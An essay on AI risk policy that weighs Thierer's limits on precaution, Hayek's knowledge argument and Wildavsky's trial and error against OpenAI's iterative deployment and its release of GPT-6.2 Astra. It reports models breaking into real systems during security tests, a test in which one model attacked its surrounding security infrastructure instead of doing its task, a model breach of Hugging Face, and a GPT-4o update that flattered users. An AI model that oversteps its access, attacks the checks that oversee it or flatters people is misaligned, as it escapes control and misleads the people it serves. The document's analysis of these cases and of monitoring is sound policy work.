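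Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. Martin writes that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Some of these incidents happened in tests run by outsiders. In one case OpenAI described, the AI Security Institute had given the models internet access so they could work more like real attackers. Better training may make such incidents rarer. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Nobody knows how likely a large and lasting loss of control is.

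Tangibility is easier to judge. A deadly pathogen is a physical danger. Stolen data is not physical, but the losses are real, and some cyberattacks do physical damage. The National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face was also tangible, but an AI takeover of society exists so far only in arguments and models of the future.

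The evidence on immediacy has changed fastest. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into its hardest simulated network, which officials had not expected any model to solve until next year. The danger from cyberattack is now immediate, but an official who applied the test in April could reasonably have called it distant. Safeguards take time to build, so officials who must wait until a danger is immediate may act too late. The timelines for a biological attack and for a serious loss of control are unclear, and in Thierer's table an unclear timeline counts against precaution.

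Most victims of cyberattacks can restore their systems, although they cannot get their secrets back. An epidemic is much harder to reverse. Loss of control could be irreversible, but developers did recover from this year's incidents. Irreversibility also depends on how a company releases its model, because it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not one that other people have downloaded.

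Cyberattacks may not qualify as catastrophic. Zero Energy represents a single company, and the NotPetya malware of 2017, often called the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion in damage, far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. Cheap attacks could raise the total damage, since a thousand at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to $168,000, though real networks have defenders. Biological weapons fit the definition more easily, since Covid-19 showed that a pathogen can kill millions of people. The worst forms of loss of control would be catastrophic by anyone's definition.

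Thierer's exception is either very narrow or very wide, depending on whether he means that a harm must have all five properties or only one. If it needs all five, a severe cyberattack, a biological attack and loss of control probably don't qualify, because all three fall short on probability and loss of control also falls short on immediacy. If one is enough, all three qualify, but so does any tangible danger, such as a faulty toaster.

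### Why "highly probable" is the wrong test

The probability test also conflicts with the benefit-cost analysis that Thierer asks for. Suppose that one technology has a 90% chance of killing 100 people and another has a 1% chance of killing a million. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected loss:

- 0.90 × 100 = 90 expected deaths
- 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

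A 1% chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, about 111 times the 90 expected from the smaller disaster, yet only the smaller disaster is highly probable. The chance of a million deaths would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000, for the two to be equal in expectation. Thierer's own example of uranium fails the test of high probability, because few people who bought some would ever manage to build a bomb. Governments restrict it because of what those few could do.

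He has a reason for wanting such a test. An estimate of 1% for a disaster that has never happened may be little more than a guess, and anyone can produce an alarming expected loss by imagining enough deaths. But if the true chance were a tenth of that, the expected loss would still be 1,000 deaths. Requiring good evidence of how the disaster would happen protects against invented numbers better than requiring a high probability does.

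A large expected loss does not justify every restriction, either. If a rule cut the chance of the big disaster from 1% to 0.9%, it would reduce expected deaths from 10,000 to 9,000, and officials would have to weigh those 1,000 lives against the benefits lost through delay. A company deciding whether to hold back a model has to make the same comparison.

### The argument from ruin

Some writers think expected loss understates the worst risks. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, and four co-authors argued in a 2014 paper that ruin needs separate treatment. By ruin they mean a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as human extinction. Averages are a good guide when later gains can make up for earlier losses, which is impossible after ruin.

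Taleb and his co-authors also stress that small risks accumulate. If every venture carries the same independent chance of ruin, *p*, the chance of surviving *n* ventures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 ventures is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone whose activity could cause ruin on a global scale, and leave local harms to ordinary risk management. They classify the risks of nuclear power as mostly local, but see genetically engineered crops as a possible source of ruin.

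The formula assumes that every venture carries the same risk. If each venture instead halved the risk of the next, starting from 0.1%, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 0.2%. So the argument is strongest against a developer whose models grow more dangerous while its safeguards stay the same.

Critics reply that tiny probabilities can then justify anything. If ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit, and people can imagine such a chance for almost every activity. They can also imagine one for inaction, since a technology that nobody developed might have stopped a plague, which brings back Sunstein's objection. Philosophers discuss a similar problem called "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets a man to hand over his wallet by threatening a harm large enough to make up for its implausibility.

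Taleb and his co-authors answer that most activities have no plausible way of harming the whole system, so their rule does not apply to them. That limit is sensible, but their use of it is not reassuring. In 2014 they applied the rule to genetically engineered crops, although American farmers had grown them for almost two decades and it was hard to see how the harm would spread across the world. OpenAI's requirement of a plausible and measurable path to severe harm is stricter. Of the dangers OpenAI tracks, an engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person fits the argument from ruin much better than a cyberattack does. Loss of control fits only if it could be both global and permanent, and people disagree about whether it could.

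### Thierer on catastrophic AI risk

In his 2023 paper, Thierer accepts that some uses of AI may need precautionary rules. He names pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, and autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". He says everyone would agree that the risk from autonomous weapons is "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", but he does not ask whether it is highly probable.

Thierer is far less willing to restrict general capabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity cannot handle existential risks, those that threaten its survival, by trial and error. Thierer replies that this does not make precaution the right default, and that "the greatest of all risks lies in efforts to avoid risk altogether". Much of his case is about feasibility. He expects no major power to stop developing AI while its rivals continue, and he thinks computing is harder to control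 than uranium because code is intangible and has endless legitimate uses. These are serious objections to a global ban, but they are weaker against a safeguard that one government or company could adopt alone.

Thierer also recalls that in 1951 Bertrand Russell warned that human life might end within the century unless a single government controlled the major weapons. No world government emerged, and humanity survived. But survival is poor evidence that the danger was small, and governments did restrict nuclear weapons in those decades. Thierer concedes that nobody can say how much their agreements helped.

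In September 2023, he wrote on the blog Technology Liberation Front that some pundits and policymakers were close to replacing a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with a very real one, authoritarian control over computing and science. Sunstein's point about risks on both sides partly supports him. But by calling one risk real and the other hypothetical, he assumes the result of the comparison Sunstein wanted people to make.

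In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman warned that the bill would damage growth, national security and freedom of speech. They also said it contradicted Sanders's earlier plans to fund public programs from AI companies' returns, which a pause would shrink, and suggested that his real purpose might be government control.

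The charge of authoritarianism is easier to bring against a bill like this than against a narrow law, such as one requiring strong safeguards only for a model that government testers had seen break into a hardened network without help. Thierer's own exception leaves room for such a law if one of his five properties is enough and the law's benefits exceed its costs. The charge applies even less to OpenAI's own decision to delay Astra.

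## The knowledge argument: from Hayek's planner to a company's own thresholds

In addition to his burden-of-proof argument against advance regulation, Thierer argues that officials cannot know enough to write good rules for a technology that people have barely begun to use. This argument comes from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who spent much of his career explaining why central planning fails. Hayek was writing about governments that tried to run whole economies, so his reasoning is harder to apply to a safety rule, and harder still to apply to a rule that a company writes for itself.

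### Hayek's case against the planner

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, began with a problem that he thought other economists had assumed away. If one person knew every resource, every preference and every method of production, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. Nobody knows all that, so a society has to find some way to use knowledge that no single person has. His argument can be set out in six steps:

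1. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine that stands idle, another of a ship about to sail half empty.
2. Much of this knowledge cannot go into statistics. To produce a total, a statistician has to treat things as alike although they differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision at hand.
3. The facts keep changing, so a central board that gathers them may find that they are already out of date.
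4. A central planner therefore cannot collect the knowledge that a good plan would need, and has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".
5. The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices tell him most of what he needs to know about it.
6. An economy in which many people make their own plans, guided by prices, will therefore use more of the available knowledge than an economy with a single plan.

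Hayek illustrates the fifth step with tin. A mine may close, or somebody may find a profitable new use for the metal. Either way the price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, why the price rose.

Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose them. But he argued that scientific knowledge is only a small part of the knowledge an economy depends on. He also mentioned a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, which he said few people like when they see it. In this arrangement, which he called monopoly, organized industries do the planning.

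### Competition as a way of finding things out

In 1945 Hayek wrote mostly about knowledge that people already had. He went further in a 1968 lecture in German, later published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), where he argued that competition brings out facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. Similarly, companies learn what customers want, and how cheaply they can supply it, by competing with one another.

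He also explained why people cannot simply report what they know to the government. Much of a person's skill is an ability to notice opportunities, which even that person could not fully write down. People use this ability only when prices show them where to look.

So nobody can predict what competition will find. Nobody can measure how well it worked in a particular case either, because that would require knowing everything there was to discover. Hayek thought the only possible test was to compare whole societies, and that those relying on competition had clearly done better historically. He warned that discovery fails when a majority can stop the few people willing to experiment.

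### From planning to regulation

Thierer opens his book with a quotation from Hayek and uses both arguments against regulators. He says that officials lack the knowledge to "perfectly plan for every conceivable outcome", especially in information technology, where markets change faster than the law. He would therefore have every new technology rule expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renewed it.

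Thierer's best example of discovery concerns personal data. In 2013 Edith Ramirez, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies should not collect personal information they did not need for an identified purpose. Thierer replied that translation tools, spam filters and traffic maps exist partly because somebody found a new use for old data. A company that had to state every purpose in advance might never have found those uses. He preferred the approach of another commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, who asked regulators to show "humility" and to check whether existing law could handle a problem before writing new rules.

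Other writers have since applied Hayek's argument to AI. The Daily Economy's opinion piece *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* argues that no panel of officials could match the distributed intelligence of a free society. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock also expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, partly because experts tend to misjudge exponential trends. They point out that the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year for more than a decade.

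But regulating takes much less knowledge than planning. Hayek's planner has to decide how much tin every factory gets, while an official who bans a poison only has to know that it is poisonous and roughly what people will lose without it. Much of that is scientific knowledge, which Hayek thought experts could command. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that a government could prohibit certain poisonous substances, or require special precautions in their use, without undermining competition. These rules don't require perfect planning for every conceivable outcome, so Thierer holds regulators to a standard they do not have to meet.

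The knowledge argument is therefore strong against rules that tell developers how to build a model, or that depend on officials foreseeing how everyone will use it. It is weaker against a rule about one well-understood danger, and weaker still against California's SB 53, which leaves each large developer to write its own framework and so uses what the developer knows.

### Companies plan too

Eight years before Hayek's essay, Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that market economies are full of planning. He observed that when a worker moves from one department of a company to another, he usually goes because his employer told him to, not because a price has changed. Coase quoted another economist's description of companies as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation".

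Coase asked why these islands exist if prices coordinate production so well, and answered that using the market costs money. Buyers have to find out prices, then negotiate and sign a separate contract for each transaction. An employer can replace many of those contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But as a company takes on more activities, its managers make more mistakes, particularly when the activities differ widely or prices change often, and eventually the company handles them worse than the market would. It should stop growing when organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from somebody else.

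In a footnote, Coase considered the reply that if businessmen can plan, the state can too. He thought there was an important difference, because a government imposes its plan on industry, while companies arise voluntarily when they are a more efficient way to organize production. Hayek made room for this as well. He used "planning" for any set of decisions about resources and defined competition as planning by many separate people. On either account, a developer that decides which of its own models to release is doing what companies in a market normally do. (Hayek had a separate objection to coercion, which he defined as making one person serve another's purposes, but it does not depend on who knows what.)

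A developer also knows far more about its own model than an outsider does. It has the training records, the results of failed experiments, versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, and logs of what users ask for. Regulators may not know that a dangerous model exists. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a duty to report serious incidents helps with this, but notes that the act explicitly defines them only for AI systems, not for the general-purpose models on which companies build those systems. Even with better reporting, officials would usually learn about a problem after the developer did.

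So far, Hayek's argument supports self-imposed policies over government mandates. If somebody has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, the company that built it is closest to Hayek's "man on the spot".

### Working through one biology threshold

Capability thresholds are hard to apply because they are partly forecasts about people outside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for models that could help people with only basic technical training make known biological weapons. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on what those people already know, where they get stuck and what other help they could find.

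Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 show how much a developer can measure. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that a ratio of five or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the danger, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

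The two scores are measurements, but the limit of 2.8 rests on assumptions about the world. A simple formula shows why. Let *N* be the number of people who would seriously try to use the model for an attack in a given year, and let *s* be the share of them whom the safeguards fail to stop. Each would succeed with probability *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it. The expected number of additional successful attacks is then:

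*N* × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose the model raises a would-be attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2.5%, and the safeguards fail to stop one attacker in ten. If ten people try each year, the model adds 0.015 successful attacks a year, or about one every 67 years. If a thousand people try, it adds 1.5 a year. The model multiplies the chance of success by 2.5 in both cases, and the developer couldn't learn from anything in its laboratory how many people will try.

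Four groups hold different parts of the answer:

| Who | What they know best | What they mostly lack |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | How well the model performs without its refusals, how often safeguards fail in tests, what its users ask | How many people want such a weapon, what they can do in a laboratory, what help they get elsewhere |
| Its customers | What the model is worth in their own work, which refusals block harmless research | What other users are doing, what the model can do without safeguards |
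| Outside evaluators | How models from different developers compare, how people get around safeguards | Secret intelligence, and whatever their agreements with the developer keep from them |
| The state | Intelligence on hostile groups, past plots, classified research on pathogens | The developer's training records and internal results, unless the developer shares them |

The developer and the evaluators can estimate *s* and part of the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀. If anyone has a good estimate of *N*, it is an intelligence agency. The formula leaves out the benefits of the model, which customers know most about. This is much like the situation in Hayek's first premise, and a company's safety committee faces it even though it is private.

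Laboratory work also depends on unspoken knowledge, which people learn by watching and practicing, so a good written plan may not lead to a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and still failed. A test that asks people to write plans may therefore exaggerate how much a model helps. It may also miss some of the help, for instance if the model is good at working out why an experiment went wrong. A trial in a real laboratory would measure this better but take longer, and the developer might have a newer model by the time it ended.

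Even so, the developer's problem is smaller than the planner's. The biology of dangerous pathogens is mostly the kind of knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to experts, and a few agencies, rather than millions of people, hold most of the intelligence on terrorist groups. Hayek wrote that a society can either bring all the relevant knowledge to a central authority or give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans with everyone else's. The second method would work here, because officials could brief a developer about threats and the developer could show them its test results without either running the other's organization. Stated criteria for releasing a model would also help a developer judge what officials want, but in 2026 the US government had none.

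The benefits are much harder to determine. A vaccine company, a hospital laboratory and a student may all ask nearly the same question about a virus for different reasons, and a rule that refuses all of them treats them as alike. Hayek made the same complaint about statistics. A developer can reduce the problem by checking who some of its customers are and giving them fuller access, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. This lets people who understand their own work make more of the decisions. But it favors established institutions, which can prove who they are more easily than an unknown researcher with a good idea can.

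A threshold also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. In *Regulating AI*, an interview published by the American Enterprise Institute, the policy scholar Bronwyn Howell says that setting guardrails presumes we know which harms to look for. With a new medicine, she notes, it is fairly obvious that the people who might be hurt are those who take it. She is talking about regulation, but the point applies equally to a company. A developer that tests carefully for help with weapons could still miss a harm that is not on its list. This is a reason to watch how people use a model after release, though it does not show that the developer should stop testing for the harms it can name.

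### Can competing frameworks show what works?

Hayek's 1968 lecture suggests another advantage of leaving thresholds to companies. If a government writes one rule for everyone, every developer repeats any mistake in it, but if a dozen developers write their own rules, some may find better tests or cheaper safeguards that the rest can copy. Hayek thought competition worked partly by forcing people to imitate improvements they would rather have ignored.

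For this to happen, the frameworks have to differ. They differ in some details, such as how a developer may respond to a less careful rival, but their main structure is nearly the same. SB 53, the European code of practice and the promises that developers made in Seoul all give companies reasons to keep their frameworks similar.

Convergence can be a good sign. Car makers all put the brake pedal in the same place, and nobody thinks they should experiment with it. A shared format also makes it easier for outsiders to compare companies. But developers adopted their shared format before anyone had much evidence about which thresholds prevent disasters. If they all copied an early guess, competition has revealed very little about which thresholds work, and a mistake in the template could affect the whole industry as a mistake in a law would. The industry would then have moved some way towards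 Hayek's halfway house, even if nobody intended it and the companies still competed hard for customers.

Observers would be slow to learn which framework was safest, even if the frameworks were very different, because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. If one company's framework leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's leaves an independent 2% chance, the chance that neither company has a catastrophe in ten years is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 74%. A decade of competition would therefore probably produce no catastrophe to learn from, even though one company was twice as dangerous as the other. If only one of them did have a catastrophe in a given year, there is about a one-in-three chance that it would be the safer one, and observers might then copy the wrong framework.

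Companies can learn much more from competition about things that happen often. They can compare how many forbidden requests get past their safeguards, how many harmless ones they refuse by mistake and how quickly they notice an intruder. When OpenAI publishes Astra's refusal rate on a difficult test, another company can try to beat it. This kind of learning works better in cybersecurity than in biology, because attacks happen every day and defenders can study them. But a company could do very well on all these measures and still have set its threshold in the wrong place.

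Customers can do little to correct this. Some will switch to a competitor when a model refuses to answer, but customers rarely notice a threshold that is too high, because a model that would help a terrorist may work well for everyone else. A company is therefore more likely to lose customers for being too cautious than for being reckless.

### The missing price

In Hayek's example, manufacturers use less tin because its price has risen. There is no comparable price for the risk that a model will help someone start an epidemic. The possible victims are not party to the sale, and most do not know they are at risk, so they cannot bid against the customers who want the model released. The developer's costs need not rise when the danger does. Economists call a harm like this, which falls on people outside a transaction, an externality.

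The gap can be large. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $500 million to a developer and its customers together, but carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society as a whole would lose $500 million in expectation. If the developer has $100 billion in assets, the victims could recover no more than that from it, so its expected liability is only $100 million. The developer and its customers would still gain $400 million in expectation.

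Developers do have other reasons to be careful. A serious accident could ruin a company's reputation, business customers do not want to buy from a reckless supplier, and many people who work on these models care about what happens to strangers. But none of these reasons reflects the total cost to everyone else, as a price would.

Hayek acknowledged in *The Road to Serfdom* that prices fail when an owner cannot confine the effects of his actions to his own property, as with deforestation and factory smoke. He wrote that society must then find "some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism". Witt (2013) argues in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* that competition in innovation has ambiguous value to the common good because its consequences are inherently unpredictable. Hayek counted this unpredictability in competition's favor, since competing would be pointless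 if the result were already known, but unpredictable results can also be harmful.

A correctly set tax would give developers the missing price and let them decide how to respond. Gans (2024), in an economic model of AI adoption, considers Pigouvian taxes, which charge a company for the harm it imposes on others, and regulatory sandboxes, which allow supervised trials under relaxed rules. But to set the tax, an official would have to estimate the expected harm from each model, including the number of likely attackers, and would lack the same knowledge that a company lacks when it sets a threshold.

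Insurance looks more promising from Hayek's point of view because premiums would be real prices, set by competing insurers who would lose money if they underestimated the risks. But insurers need records of past losses and are reluctant to cover risks that could bankrupt them all at once. In 1957, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious reactor accident, Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability and promised public money for part of the rest. A developer can probably buy insurance against ordinary customer claims but not against liability for an epidemic.

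A capability threshold is a cruder substitute than either of these. It treats a model just below the line very differently from one just above it, and the people who draw the line may have misjudged the danger. Hayek's argument gives a developer good reasons to seek outside information, to make exceptions for people who know their own work and to change the threshold when the facts change. It does not justify having no threshold, because a company that releases every model it can sell is also guessing at the harm to other people, and acts as though that harm were close to zero.

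## Learning by trial and error, and OpenAI's iterative deployment

A developer that does not know how dangerous its model is could release it to find out. The fullest defense of this way of learning is *Searching for Safety* (1988) by the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer by taking risks, making errors and recovering from them. OpenAI gives a similar reason for what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases successive models so that the company and society can learn from how people use them.

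### Wildavsky's case for making mistakes

Wildavsky began with the example of jogging. People are more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting down, but regular running lowers their overall risk, so someone who avoided every dangerous moment would end up less safe. He thought danger and safety are often mixed in this way, and that people who try to remove all the danger from an activity also lose the safety.

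He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", and his doubts about it resemble Hayek's doubts about planners. Nobody can list all the dangers of something new, and money a society spends guarding against the wrong ones is gone when a different one arrives. Wealth, knowledge and good organization help against almost any danger, including those nobody predicted.

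Wildavsky called the opposite approach "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. He thought this prevented people from finding out what would make them safer, and that it could also do direct damage. A Contemporary Thinkers profile gives his example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If officials ban it, manufacturers may replace it with one that people know much less about. He also held that wealthier people are healthier, because they can afford better food and more visits to the doctor. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* explains, he concluded that a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills by making them poorer.

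Early in 1979, Wildavsky published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal that had printed the article, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his view. He wrote that accidents showed that risk was part of life.

But Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. A decade before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagined a society so precarious that "the slightest error" might spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

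### When errors teach enough to be worth making

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that nuclear power was a bad subject for trial and error, because its errors might be very large, take years to show up and be impossible to correct. A simple model shows why these things matter. Suppose a faulty product does an amount of harm *h* each day. People notice the fault after *d* days and take another *r* days to remove the product, and some harm *L* remains that nobody can undo. In return, there is a probability *q* that somebody correctly identifies the cause, and knowing it would prevent an amount of harm *B* in later products. As a way of becoming safer, the error was worth making only if:

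*q* × *B* > *h* × (*d* + *r*) + *L*

Four conditions make this more likely. The error should be small, which keeps *h* low, and visible, which keeps *d* short. It should be traceable to a cause, which raises *q*. And it should be reversible, which keeps *r* and *L* low. (The model leaves out the ordinary benefits of the product, which count in favor of a release even if nobody learns anything from it.)

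If a fault harms 1,000 people a day and takes one day to remove once somebody notices it, it harms 4,000 people when it is noticed after three days and 91,000 when it is noticed after three months. If *q* is zero, people will make the same mistake again, however much harm it did. If *L* includes the end of civilization, nobody will be left to use the lesson.

Real cases meet the conditions to different degrees. A plane crash is irreversible for the people on board, but everyone knows about it at once, the flight recorders usually help to explain it, and the loss is limited to one aircraft. Airlines have become much safer by studying crashes. The harm from asbestos was hard to notice because the cancers it causes can take decades to appear. By then, builders had put it in millions of homes.

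Wildavsky replied to Goodin that people can choose trials with small errors. If many people each try something slightly different, most mistakes will be small and others can learn from them. This is a good argument for a new kind of bicycle, but less convincing for a product that one company updates for hundreds of millions of people in a day.

### From GPT-2 to "expect the unexpected"

OpenAI's first well-known experiment with gradual release was more cautious than most of its later ones. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version, saying it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

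OpenAI released GPT-2 in small stages. When researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Releasing it in stages was sensible because anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI could not take back a version once it was out. But OpenAI could not control the pace alone. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August, before OpenAI did. Opponents of restraint can say that the delay guarded against a danger that never came, though nobody could have been sure of that in February.

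By 2023 OpenAI was arguing that releasing its systems could help make AI safer. In the essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He argued that deploying weaker systems first would help the company avoid having only "one shot to get it right" and give the public and governments time to adapt. He added that OpenAI would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and might change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. The essay's argument resembles Wildavsky's about learning from small errors, but Wildavsky would probably have been less confident that anyone could tell when to stop.

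Two years later, before an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) listed iterative deployment among the foundations of its safety framework, alongside scientific assessments and continuous refinement. In March 2025 it went further and attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an older view that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump, and that companies had to practice for it by treating weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

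Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and had since left the company, objected that this rewrote history. He said the staged release had been an early case of iterative deployment, not an alternative to it. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because the new account seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise to favor releasing the next product. This is very close to Thierer's rule, except that the company applies it instead of a regulator.

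The events of 2026 made OpenAI more cautious again. In August, OpenAI wrote that developing and testing models inside the company was itself becoming more dangerous, and that it would need stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes protections for three stages. Researchers confine models to isolated environments, staff use a model only after tests and under close monitoring, and customers get it with safeguards against misuse and unauthorized behavior. OpenAI still believes in learning as it goes, and now recommends the same approach to lawmakers. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules "as capabilities evolve".

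OpenAI's own experience shows why planning alone would not have been enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." Wildavsky would have agreed, and would have asked how quickly OpenAI could recover from the next surprise. The company has since worked on recovering faster. Its new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

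### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented public mistake began on April 24, 2025, when it started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised absurd business ideas and, in one widely shared exchange, congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

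OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The model's flattery was so ridiculous that users noticed it and were posting examples within a couple of days. A slightly subtler version might have lasted for months, because someone who believes the flattery has no reason to complain and may give the answer a good rating.

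OpenAI could trace the cause, though with some uncertainty, because it had kept the earlier version and knew what it had changed. One change was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had made the changes together, so outsiders could not easily tell how much each one mattered.

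How small the error was depends on whether you count the harm per conversation or across all users. Most conversations probably did no harm. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and if one in 100,000 of them acted on dangerous encouragement, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the harm, and it would have been hard to make one.

OpenAI could reverse the update, but not anything that people had done on the model's advice. The version it restored was not clearly safe either. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. If his parents are right, the restored version already had a much worse problem, which OpenAI had not recognized from ordinary use.

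On balance the episode supports Wildavsky. OpenAI noticed an unexpected fault, removed it within days and changed its procedures. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions early, and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Its safety framework would not have caught the fault. On April 15, nine days before the update, the company had removed persuasion from the framework because such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Sycophancy is a different problem, but it was also outside the three areas the framework tracked.

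The lesson also led OpenAI to rely more on anticipation. Once it knew about sycophancy, it could test for it before a release instead of waiting for users to discover it again. Resilience is most useful for finding new dangers, and much less useful for dangers that a developer already knows how to measure.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical dangers. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to customers with a High rating for AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models were for use in ChatGPT Work, in its coding product Codex, and through the interface other companies use to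 build software.

The Preparedness Framework did not forbid this. Version 2 calls for a halt to development only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had judged one set of safeguards sufficient for GPT-6 Astra in September, so the instruction to halt had presumably lapsed. The safeguards still had to sufficiently minimize the risk, both during development and before release. Under the framework, OpenAI can also reuse safeguards from earlier releases, and it expects most new releases to need few additional ones. A Critical rating had delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks, but later models with that rating would not necessarily be delayed.

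The High rating for self-improvement has also carried modest consequences on paper. A model reaches that level when it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. The only specific safeguard the framework lists for it is strong security. Withholding the model from customers would do little to reduce this danger, because OpenAI's own researchers are the most likely to use it to build the next one.

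The company described its protections for the two models as its "strongest safeguards yet". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blogger's detailed review of the safety report that accompanied the release, lists several kinds:

- training to refuse harmful requests, and automatic checks while the model is running;
- tighter security, and controls on the company's own use of the models;
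- protections against distillation, in which another developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one;
- closer monitoring and further checks on the model's behavior because of the self-improvement rating.

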